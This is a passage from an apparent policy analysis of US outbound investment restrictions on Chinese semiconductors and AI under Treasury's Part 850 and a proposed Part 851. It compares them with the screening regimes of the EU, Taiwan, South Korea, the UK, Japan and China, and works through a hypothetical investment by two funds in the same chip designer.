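Several of these additions have a precedent in *Semiconductors critical to national security*, the list in the Code of Federal Regulations that NIST wrote for the CHIPS Act subsidies. The list includes compound semiconductors, silicon photonic chips and chips hardened against radiation by their manufacturing process. Under the subsidy rule, listing a chip only prevents companies from treating it as legacy, while the Treasury would ban outbound investment in the same technologies.

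NIST's list also includes FDSOI chips of any generation, except for the packaging of those at 28 nanometres or older. This gives some support to the reading that Part 850's ban covers all FDSOI factories, since another agency considered the technology sensitive at any node.

### Optical parts for data centres

Electrical signals at the speeds AI servers use fade within a few metres of copper cable. For longer distances, an optical transceiver turns the signal into light and sends it down a glass fibre. Photonic chips do this by guiding light along tiny channels and switching it on and off billions of times a second. The channels are hundreds of nanometres wide because light won't fit into much less, so a factory whose transistor technology is two decades behind can still make a modern photonic chip. Node limits therefore don't identify advanced photonic chips, just as they don't identify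 advanced radiation-hardened chips.

A transceiver usually plugs into the front of a network switch, and the electrical signal from the switch's processor loses power on the way there. In co-packaged optics, the manufacturer puts the photonic chips in the same package as the processor, which shortens that path from many centimetres to a few millimetres and saves energy. Nvidia announced such switches in 2025.

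Rhodium Group classes the optical entries as controls on AI data-centre hardware. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, launched in 2025, shows why that hardware matters. It uses thousands of optical transceivers to link 384 Ascend 910C chips, each capable of 800 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Together the chips reach about 307 petaflops, against about 180 for Nvidia's GB200 system with 72 chips. Each Nvidia chip is about three times as fast, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips and uses much more electricity. TPP is calculated for each chip separately, so it doesn't reflect the performance gained by linking more of them.

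The usual argument for outbound controls is weaker here because China doesn't need much help to catch up. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) reported in August that China has 56 per cent of the world market for these parts and that the US communications regulator wanted to ban imports of the Chinese ones. In July, *GlobalFoundries lands US$300M CHIPS backing for AI silicon photonics* (Li, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department might give GlobalFoundries $300 million to speed up American work on photonic chips. The government seems at least as concerned about US dependence on China as about China's armed forces, since the import ban, the subsidy and the investment ban are all aimed at the same parts.

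Two of the largest Chinese transceiver makers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, are listed in Shenzhen. The Associated Press reported that the proposal would exclude stock purchases, so Americans could still buy their shares. The ban would affect start-ups and joint ventures. It could also affect some investors who are partway through a deal. Wiley notes that the proposed rules are not retroactive, but Part 850 treats the conversion of a loan into shares as a separate transaction. If the Treasury keeps that approach, an American who made a convertible loan to a Chinese photonics start-up in 2025, and reported it as required, may be barred from converting it in 2027.

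### More reports, and a looser rule for old machines

The notifiable class would grow at both ends of the production process. It would include testing contractors, which Part 850 apparently does not cover, and makers of test equipment and of back-end machines, such as those that attach wires to simple chips. It would also include interconnects for high-performance computing, the switches and cables that link many servers so that they work as one machine. BIS dropped link speed from its test for AI chips in 2023, but the Treasury would now at least learn which Chinese network companies receive American investment. The line between this entry and the ban on optical components needs to be drawn carefully, because the fastest interconnects contain items covered by both.

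The entry for mature-node equipment appears to relax the current ban, which applies regardless of node. If some front-end machines become notifiable, the ban must then cover only the others. In 2024, the Treasury refused the Semiconductor Industry Association's request to exclude older equipment. The Act may explain why the Treasury changed its position, since a machine for 180-nanometre chips is hard to call advanced.

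Few Chinese toolmakers would benefit. Naura and AMEC sell machines for both old and new nodes, and the current rule bans American investment in a company that does any amount of prohibited work. Only a company that made nothing but older machines could take American money, and if it began work on more advanced ones, it would have to give up either that work or the money. A company that sells the same machine for both markets would be hard to classify, since many etching and cleaning machines work at 28 nanometres and, with adjustments, at 7.

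American executives at foreign companies would also have to notify the Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct, according to Rhodium Group. At present, they need only stay out of decisions on prohibited deals. An American in charge of acquisitions at a German chipmaker, for example, would have to file when the company bought a stake in a Chinese designer of microcontrollers. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate the arrangements for such executives to recuse themselves, and some companies may prefer to give the job to someone who is not American.

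### Why drop the thresholds for AI but not for chips?

Part 850 sorts AI developers partly by how much computing they used to train a system. The ban begins at 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ for a system trained mainly on biological sequences, and the reporting duty begins at 10²³. Part 851 would drop these thresholds and ban investment in any developer of a "super intelligence system". The term covers ordinary AI, which Trump renamed by executive order. Rhodium Group reads dropping the thresholds as an admission that the technology changes too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

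The chip limits are also dated, since 3A090.a is still based on a chip from 2020. Numerical limits are still reasonable for chips, though, because TPP measures what the finished chip can do. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 keeps that TPP even if better software makes its work more useful. Training compute, by contrast, measures what goes into an AI system, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount.

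The chip industry also makes a vast number of harmless low-end chips. A washing-machine controller has a TPP of about 0.013, less than 1/300,000 of the limit, so any sensible threshold would separate it from an AI processor. By contrast, a small AI model trained on the outputs of last year's best model may perform nearly as well. The Act also lets the Treasury ban investment only in "advanced" chip technology, a word it does not apply to AI systems, so a ban on investment in all chips would probably be unlawful.

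None of this requires the limit to stay at 4,800. The Treasury has addressed the weaknesses of TPP by adding memory and optics, which the formula omits, to the list beside it, but has kept the limit that BIS set in 2022.

The flat AI ban would also make the chip limits less important. Rhodium Group says the proposed definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots and self-driving cars. If a private Chinese company sold a car chip with a TPP of 1,000 together with driver-assistance software it had trained itself, an investment in the company would be banned because of the software, whereas the chip alone would only make the investment notifiable. Most companies that design AI chips also write some AI software for them. If a company trains its own models, lawyers might never need to calculate the TPP of its chips.

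### More blacklists and a wider test of Chinese control

An otherwise notifiable investment is already prohibited if its target is on the Entity List or certain other government lists. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the Treasury would add two more lists. The first is the Pentagon's list, under section 1260H of the 2021 defence act, of companies it considers part of or linked to China's military. The second is a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern, which will rarely matter for chips.

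In January 2025 the 1260H list included SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. The technical limits already rule out private investment in all three, so adding the list to the rules changes little for them. It matters more for companies that make ordinary chips and for related companies. According to Rhodium Group, a deal becomes prohibited if the target "or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries" is on a list. Part 850 does not extend its Entity List provision this way, so a subsidiary that BIS has not named can still raise money from American investors.

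Much will depend on what "affiliate" means. The Pentagon put Tencent, the internet company, on the list in January 2025, and Tencent holds minority stakes in hundreds of companies. If a 20 per cent stake makes a company its affiliate, one Pentagon decision could close off a good part of China's start-ups to American investors. A chip designer could lose its eligibility because of something a shareholder did in another industry.

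The proposal would also cover more companies based outside China. A company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person can direct its management. Its principal place of business would include the place where it mainly does its work, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group traces these changes to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify its review of an investment in Manus by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. A chip designer could have made the same move by registering in Singapore and leaving its engineers in Shanghai.

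The control test is broader than this problem requires. It covers direction by any Chinese citizen or permanent resident, "by contract, or otherwise". Founders often still run their companies after selling most of the shares. A start-up in the Netherlands run by a founder who is a Chinese citizen could therefore count as Chinese, even if it had no staff, customers or investors in China. Americans would then be barred from funding its photonic chips.

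According to Latham & Watkins' comparison, the 50 per cent rule in the Act concerns ownership, while Part 850 also counts a company as Chinese if Chinese chip companies in which it has a stake account for most of its revenue or spending. A final rule that followed the Act closely would drop this financial test. The control test would not replace it, because that test depends on who directs the parent company, not what the parent owns.

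### The November 2026 export rule

On 19 November 2026, four weeks after the Treasury published its proposal, BIS changed the export rules for AI chips. Since the investment ban takes its limits from 3A090.a, a change to that entry would have changed the ban as well. None of the changes that the Bureau of Industry and Security describes in its summary of the rule alters the performance limits. They concern who may receive or use the chips:

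- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for recommendation systems.
- A data centre that already serves such customers and wants to continue must obtain a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions later.
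- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to show that an advanced logic chip made for them abroad is below the limits.
- BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that it had never enforced.

The change for chip designers affects the presumption that a logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or less belongs in 3A090.a. That presumption is not a performance parameter, so it does not directly affect investors. A Chinese designer may still find it harder to get its chips made in Taiwan and turn to SMIC instead. That would weaken the designer's prospects, since SMIC's most advanced lines are behind TSMC's, but would not change the legal classification of an investment in it.

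Under the rule on data centres, BIS now controls the renting of computing power, but renting is not among the chip activities on the Treasury's list. An American could therefore fund a Chinese company that rents foreign servers, provided that the company develops no AI. That condition will exclude most companies that want large amounts of computing power, so the flat AI ban covers investments that the chip definitions miss.

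### First reactions

Law firms disagree about how much the proposal changes. Wiley describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered, while WilmerHale sees a major expansion and advises investors to expect a heavier compliance burden. Wiley is right that the framework of bans and reports stays the same, but WilmerHale's description is more accurate for chip investors. Memory, optics and power electronics attract a good deal of venture capital, and the proposal would ban some investments in each field that now only have to be reported.

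Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the proposal. He told the Associated Press that it signals to markets that the government is watching where American capital goes, and that capital can speed up military technology just as technology transfer can. Rhodium Group found the timing more notable. The administration had been making deals with Beijing over chip exports, and companies might have taken this as a sign that partnerships with Chinese technology firms were safe again, but the breadth of the proposal suggests they are not.

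The Treasury Department is accepting comments until 7 December 2026. The statutory deadline for the final rule is only 96 days later, although Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process". In 2024 the Treasury took a little under three months after comments closed to issue its final rule, and it made almost no changes to the chip definitions.

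## How other jurisdictions define and screen outbound chip investment

The Treasury's rules bind US persons, so they don't apply to a fund in Munich with no American owners, managers or staff. European and German law determine what that fund may buy in China, and they are much less restrictive. American officials consider what a Chinese company could achieve with American money and advice. Officials in Taipei, Seoul, London and Tokyo mostly consider whether a deal will transfer their own country's technology abroad, and they define sensitive chips accordingly.

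### The European Union

The European Commission published a white paper on outbound investment in January 2024. According to Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks, the Commission was concerned that European investment could support the development of "military and intelligence" capabilities elsewhere. The paper proposed no controls because the Commission did not know what Europeans were investing in. In the consultation that followed, the chip industry association SEMI wanted companies to remain "as free as possible" in their investment decisions, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Publishes Recommendations on Outbound Investments*. SEMI also wanted to know how any measures would treat a company's investment in its own foreign subsidiaries.

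The EU's main result so far is *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025), which asks member states to review their investors' deals in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 1 January 2021. The recommendation is not binding, and as Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025) points out, it does not specify whether governments should examine a deal before or after it closes.

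The Commission refers to "advanced semiconductors" in its introduction, but its definition has no threshold. It covers any technology or know-how related to

- designing chips, including reusable circuit designs (IP cores)
- EDA software for chips or advanced packaging
- fabricating, assembling, testing and packaging chips
- manufacturing equipment, with its core components and software
- materials such as specialty chemicals, rare gases and wafers

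This wording settles several questions that Part 850 leaves open. It covers testing contractors, makers of blank wafers, suppliers of important machine parts and firms that license IP cores. It also extends to "other semiconductors", which include photonic chips, sensors and discrete devices such as single transistors.

For AI, the Commission's recommendation does set a numerical threshold. It covers generative systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as well as some systems trained on biological data or designed for biotechnology, space or defence. The US Treasury now proposes numerical limits for chips but none for AI. The Commission is collecting information, so a broad definition of chips doesn't block any deals. The Treasury needs a limit because it bans investments.

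Member states are supposed to judge each deal individually instead of applying a threshold. They consider how mature the technology is, whether the destination country already has it, and how that country has acquired technology in the past. An investment in a designer of washing-machine controllers would presumably be rated low risk, since China has hundreds of such companies. Member states can consider facts that a formula leaves out, such as a company's customers, but investors can't determine the outcome in advance.

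The Commission shares the Treasury's view that an investor's help matters as well as the money. Its review excludes stakes that give no control and serve only to earn a return. It includes venture capital that comes with benefits such as management help and introductions, but only if the investor has expertise or has invested in one of the three fields before. A wealthy family making its first chip investment would therefore fall outside the review. But the European review is wider than the American rule in that it covers the transfer of intellectual property and know-how to set up or maintain a business abroad, even if the European company buys no shares.

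Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* (2025) notes that the Commission names no country as a target. Governments may concentrate on riskier destinations, but a German investment in a Texas chip designer is formally within the review too. The Commission lists violations of the UN Charter among the relevant past behaviour, which evidently refers to Russia.

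Member states sent interim reports in July 2025, and their full reports were due on 30 June 2026. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) found no details yet of a possible EU screening mechanism. Dechert describes progress as gradual and notes that investment policy is still mainly a national responsibility. Governments may classify the data they collect and don't have to publish their reports, so outsiders can't tell how many chip deals they found or whether any looked dangerous. Nearly three years after the white paper, the process has produced a common list of technologies and a method for assessing risk, but no EU power to stop a deal.

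Some member states have national powers that can serve a similar purpose. Italy's "golden power" law lets the government veto a strategic company's decision to transfer assets or technology abroad. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to block major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving production and know-how to China. It suspended the order in November, after China restricted exports from Nexperia's factory there and European carmakers began to run short of parts. Nexperia makes mostly diodes and single transistors, which no country's list of advanced chips would include. The Dutch government was worried about losing the supply of these simple parts rather than about China's military gaining powerful chips.

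### Taiwan

Taiwan has the oldest detailed controls on investment in Chinese chip factories, or wafer fabs. Its companies need the economics ministry's permission for any investment in mainland China, and since 2002 the ministry has had special rules for wafer fabs.

Taiwan's government at first allowed only plants for 8-inch wafers, at 250 nanometres or older. According to TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002), an applicant had to be a Taiwanese wafer manufacturer that had already begun mass production at its own 12-inch fab in Taiwan. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so it yields more chips per pass through the machines. Wafer size affects a chip's cost rather than what it can do, so Taiwan was protecting its lead in efficient manufacturing as well as its newest technology.

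In 2015 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs relaxed the rules, which had limited investors mostly to older technologies and joint ventures, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan eases curbs on its firms making semiconductors in mainland China*. Under the new rules, according to the Taipei Times' *MOEA eases China investment rule*, Taiwanese companies could wholly own up to three 12-inch plants on the mainland, provided each used technology at least one generation behind the investor's best. CENS, a Taiwanese trade news service, lists further conditions on 12-inch plants: no loans from Taiwanese banks, no job losses at home, and a matching investment plan in Taiwan.

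In February 2016, for example, the ministry approved TSMC's plan for a 12-inch wafer plant in Nanjing (Clarke, 2016, *TSMC's 300mm Chinese Wafer Fab Wins Approval*). The plant would cost about $3 billion and process 20,000 wafers a month, making 16-nanometre FinFET chips. By the time it opened in 2018, TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips in Taiwan. In 2022 the ministry let UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, buy out its Chinese partners in a Xiamen plant for 4.858 billion yuan. That plant used 28-nanometre and older processes. According to 劉, a reporter for the financial news site Cnyes, officials told UMC to guard its trade secrets, keep its technology out of China's arms industry and carry out NT$130 billion of planned investment in Taiwan.

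Unlike the American limits, Taiwan's "one generation behind" test moves as technology improves and depends on the investor. UMC stopped developing new nodes at 14 nanometres, while TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips, so by itself the test would let TSMC take far better technology to China than UMC could, though in practice American export controls prevent this. Taiwan approved TSMC's Nanjing plant, but American rules would now bar an American from buying a private stake in the subsidiary that runs it, because the subsidiary fabricates non-planar logic chips in China.

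Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reports that Taiwan plans to extend the one-generation rule, known as "N-1", beyond China to TSMC's factories in the United States, with penalties for violations and closer control of outbound chip investment generally. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), in *Investing In... 2026*, list the grounds for refusing an outbound investment: harm to national security, serious harm to Taiwan's economy, conflict with international agreements, and unresolved major labour disputes. The authorities can also order a company to withdraw from an existing investment if the harm is serious.

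A fixed threshold exists as well, in a separate list of core technologies. The December 2023 version covers chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or less, with the key gases, chemicals and equipment, and some advanced packaging. The Control Yuan's *調查報告*, an investigation report that Taiwan's government watchdog completed in March 2025, reproduces a draft from October 2024 with several additions:

- designing high-performance chips for AI
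- designing circuits that link small dies at high bandwidth
- designing or making gallium nitride radio amplifiers
- making silicon carbide chips for high voltages
- designing and making chips for very low temperatures

Taiwan's list already included silicon photonic packaging, so Taiwan had identified much of what the US Treasury would propose to add two years later. The entry for AI chips has no performance figure. Neither version of the list includes EDA software, and Taiwan has no EDA supplier comparable to Synopsys or Cadence.

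The core-technology list mainly increases the criminal penalties for stealing trade secrets. Chuang and Lin report in *Taiwan chip foundries' existing China investment not affected* that the list does not determine which investments the ministry approves, and that Wang Mei-hua, then economics minister, confirmed that foundries' existing plants in China could continue.

The Control Yuan found the system too fragmented. Investment permits, export licences and trade-secret law come under different statutes, and some companies invest in China without applying for a permit. Its investigation followed a 2023 Bloomberg report that four Taiwanese firms were helping to build Huawei-linked chip plants in Shenzhen. The firms said they had supplied things such as interiors, water treatment and chemical pipework, not chipmaking machines. A permit for new investment does little to control such work, especially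 when a subsidiary already in China does it. Part 850 would not cover it either, because fitting out a factory is not a listed activity.

### South Korea

South Korea regulates the export of technology, whether a company sells it, licenses it or takes it to its own factory abroad. The trade and industry ministry keeps two lists that matter for chips. The list of national core technologies is older and broader, while the list of national advanced strategic technologies dates from 2023. The table gives some of the limits as of 2024.

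| Technology | National core technology | National advanced strategic technology |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry processes | 30 nm or less | 14 nm or less |
| DRAM | 30 nm or less | 16 nm or less |
| NAND flash | 30 nm or less, or any 3D stack | 128 layers or more |
| Image sensors | Pixels of 1 micrometre or less | Pixels of 0.8 micrometres or less |
| What the owner must do before exporting it | Get approval if the state helped pay for the research; otherwise report | Get approval |

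The NAND limit in the second list is the same as the American one, and the limits for foundries and DRAM are close to it. But the Korean ministry applies its limits to technology that Korean companies own, while the US Treasury applies its limits to what a Chinese company makes. Samsung needed government clearance to make NAND flash in China. It received clearance in January 2012, and its plant in Xi'an opened two years later. A Korean venture fund that buys a tenth of a Chinese memory maker exports no technology, so neither list applies to it, even if that company's chips have 300 layers. The fund only has to report the payment under foreign exchange rules.

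Korea's lists have no entry for EDA software and no performance limit for AI chips. They cover some products by type, such as the design of mobile phone processors, regardless of speed. The lists reflect Korea's strength in memory and manufacturing.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

Neither country has a dedicated outbound rule for chips, but both have laws that apply to some deals.

The British government uses the National Security and Investment Act 2021 mainly to examine takeovers in the United Kingdom. It can also review the purchase of a stake in a foreign company that does business or supplies customers in the UK. The buyer must normally acquire more than 25 per cent of the company, or at least enough influence to affect its policy. The Act would therefore not cover a British fund that bought a tenth of a Chinese chip designer with no business in the UK.

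The Act also covers assets, including intellectual property. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing chip technology to a Beijing company. A month later it blocked a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a Bristol developer of EDA software, because it judged that the software could help build advanced chips for military use. The government based both decisions on an assessment of the individual deal. The Act does not set a chip threshold or single out any country.

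After Biden's August 2023 order on outbound investment, the British government said it would consider similar measures. In May 2024 it took the much smaller step of publishing guidance on how the existing National Security and Investment Act applies to outward investment.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires advance notice of investments abroad in a few industries, including arms and narcotics but not chips. Investors report other large direct investments afterwards, mainly for statistics. The act's technology controls are more relevant to chips. A Japanese company needs a licence to transfer controlled technology abroad, and since the end of 2024 it must also tell the economy ministry before transferring certain other technologies for production overseas. These include the know-how for photoresist, a light-sensitive lithography chemical in which Japanese companies lead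 the world. As in Korea, investors who contribute only money face few restrictions.

### China

China also limits outbound investment, but its list of sensitive industries does not include chips or design software. Under rules in force since 2018, a Chinese company needs approval to invest in a country at war or in fields such as weapons, news media, hotels and sports clubs. It normally only has to register other investments. The government drew up much of this list to stop money leaving China for property and entertainment.

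China controls chip technology through other rules. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, banned outbound investments that use technology China prohibits from export. The export catalogue includes methods of hardening chips against radiation, a technology that the US Treasury now wants American investors to avoid. A Chinese designer of such chips might be unable to move its work to Singapore, even if an investor there would pay for it.

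Chinese officials have begun to use these powers against AI companies that leave China. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese law on technology exports and outbound investment. The US Treasury had already looked into American investment in Manus because of the company's ties to China, while the Chinese ministry was concerned that Manus might take Chinese technology abroad. A chip start-up that left China in the same way could face both objections.

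Since 15 September 2026 China has also been able to stop its citizens leaving the country if their departure could endanger key industries or technologies, according to Focus Taiwan's *中国の「出入国管理規定」あす施行 台湾の半導体人材などにリスク＝大陸委* (2026). A Taiwanese official warned that semiconductor engineers from Taiwan were among those at risk when travelling to China. The rules restrict travel rather than investment, but a foreign investor who backs a Chinese design team in the hope of moving it abroad now has to consider that the engineers may not be able to leave.

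### American efforts to bring partners into line

The United States was pressing Taiwan about outbound chip investment long before Part 850. In 2003 a Pentagon official, Richard Lawless, told a meeting in San Jose that included TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that Taiwanese companies had to consider security when they built plants in China. According to the Control Yuan, two American officials also urged Taiwan's National Security Council that year to control high-tech exports to China because China might use them in missiles.

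Recent efforts rely more on trade deals. In May 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to cooperate on investment security as part of a tariff deal. In August the EU accepted similar language that explicitly mentions outbound investment reviews. The European Commission had already said, when it issued its recommendation, that it looked forward to discussing outbound screening with allies. None of these texts requires anyone to ban an investment or adopt an American chip threshold.

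The agreement with Taiwan goes further. The American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO, which serve as de facto embassies, signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* in February 2026. Thomson Reuters' *US-Taiwan Reciprocal Trade Agreement Signed* lists "comprehensive inbound and outbound investment screening" and alignment on export controls among the agreement's contents. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) reports that Taiwan promised to write further rules against the diversion of advanced chips and related equipment. Taiwan also has a duty that applies to goods, not investment. If the United States restricts imports from another country for security reasons, Taiwan must adopt measures of equivalent effect once the two sides have agreed which country they cover.

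The deal still needed approval from Taiwan's parliament, where the opposition has a majority, when it was signed, according to The Standard's *US, Taiwan finalize deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods*. A similar agreement with Malaysia, published by the country's trade ministry, MITI, also lists closer alignment on economic security among its aims.

So far this has had a clearer effect on export controls. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which BIS controls some products made abroad with American technology, software or machines. Taiwanese officials would then enforce requirements that American law already places on Taiwanese companies. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to obtain AI servers through Taiwan, but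 it would not restrict buying shares in that company.

Export controls are also easier for countries to align than outbound investment rules. Allies already share lists of controlled goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the United States can pressure foreign manufacturers that depend on American machines. It has no similar leverage over a European venture fund. The best incentive it can offer other countries is the Treasury's power to exempt deals in countries that address the risks of outbound investment themselves, and that mainly benefits American investors.

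### One chip designer, two funds

The table compares the main rules as they apply to a chip investment.

| Jurisdiction | How the rules define an advanced chip | Is EDA software named? | What happens to the deal | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Part 850) | Numerical limits on computing power, node and memory, plus transistor type, materials and packaging | Yes | Banned or reported, depending on the target's work | China, with Hong Kong and Macau |
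| European Union | No threshold; all semiconductors | Yes | Governments asked to monitor; no EU power to block | All non-EU countries |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing one generation behind the investor's best; separate core list from 14 nm | No | Approved or refused case by case | Mainland China under special rules; other countries under general ones |
| South Korea | Limits on node, memory layers and product type | No | Technology exports approved or reported; money alone not restricted | All |
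| United Kingdom | No threshold in the Act | Not in the Act | Government may review and block some deals | All, if the target or asset has a British link |
| Japan | No threshold for investment | Not for investment | Mostly reported afterwards; controlled technology needs a licence | All |
| China | No chip entry in the investment rules | No | Most deals registered; banned technology may not leave | All |

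Suppose a private company in Shanghai designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,400 and wants to raise money for the next version. It offers a tenth of its shares and a board seat to a fund in California and to another in Munich. Both have backed chip companies before.

The Californian fund may not invest because the chip is above the American limit of 4,800, but the German fund may. The European review covers the German fund's investment because a board seat brings influence and the fund knows the industry, so the German government might ask for details. The government could refuse a licence if the fund or a partner company wanted to send controlled technology to Shanghai, but the recommendation gives it no power to stop the purchase of shares.

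Changing the facts alters the American answer more often than the European one.

| Change in the facts | Californian fund | Munich fund |
|---|---|---|
| The chip has a TPP of 1,000 and nothing faster is planned | May invest but must report | May invest; still within the review |
| The company develops EDA software for old chips instead | Banned | May invest; still within the review |
| The company is listed, and the fund buys a few shares with no special rights | May invest without reporting | May invest; outside the review |
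| The company licenses IP cores and makes no chips | Unclear | May invest; within the review |

American law can still affect the fund in Munich through any Americans who manage it, who must try to prevent the deal or stay out of the decision, depending on their role. It can also apply to American pension funds and universities that invest in the fund. Part 850 exempts a passive investor who commits no more than $2 million, or who has a binding promise that its money will not go into such deals. A European fund with large American backers may find it simpler to give that promise or to avoid Chinese chip designers altogether.

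A Munich fund with no American ties gains from the difference in rules. With the Californians out of the bidding, it may buy its shares more cheaply and form a closer relationship with the company. Whether the American ban serves its purpose depends on whether the German partner on the board is as useful to the company as the Californian would have been. The ban has changed little except who profits if the company mainly needed cash, but the Munich fund is a poorer substitute if the company needed contacts at American design companies.

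The German fund also faces some risk from American rules. No American can buy its stake until the designer lists its shares, so the fund would have fewer potential buyers if it wanted to sell before then. If the president used the sanctions power in the COINS Act against the designer, the fund might struggle to find a bank willing to handle the sale, even though its purchase was legal in Germany.
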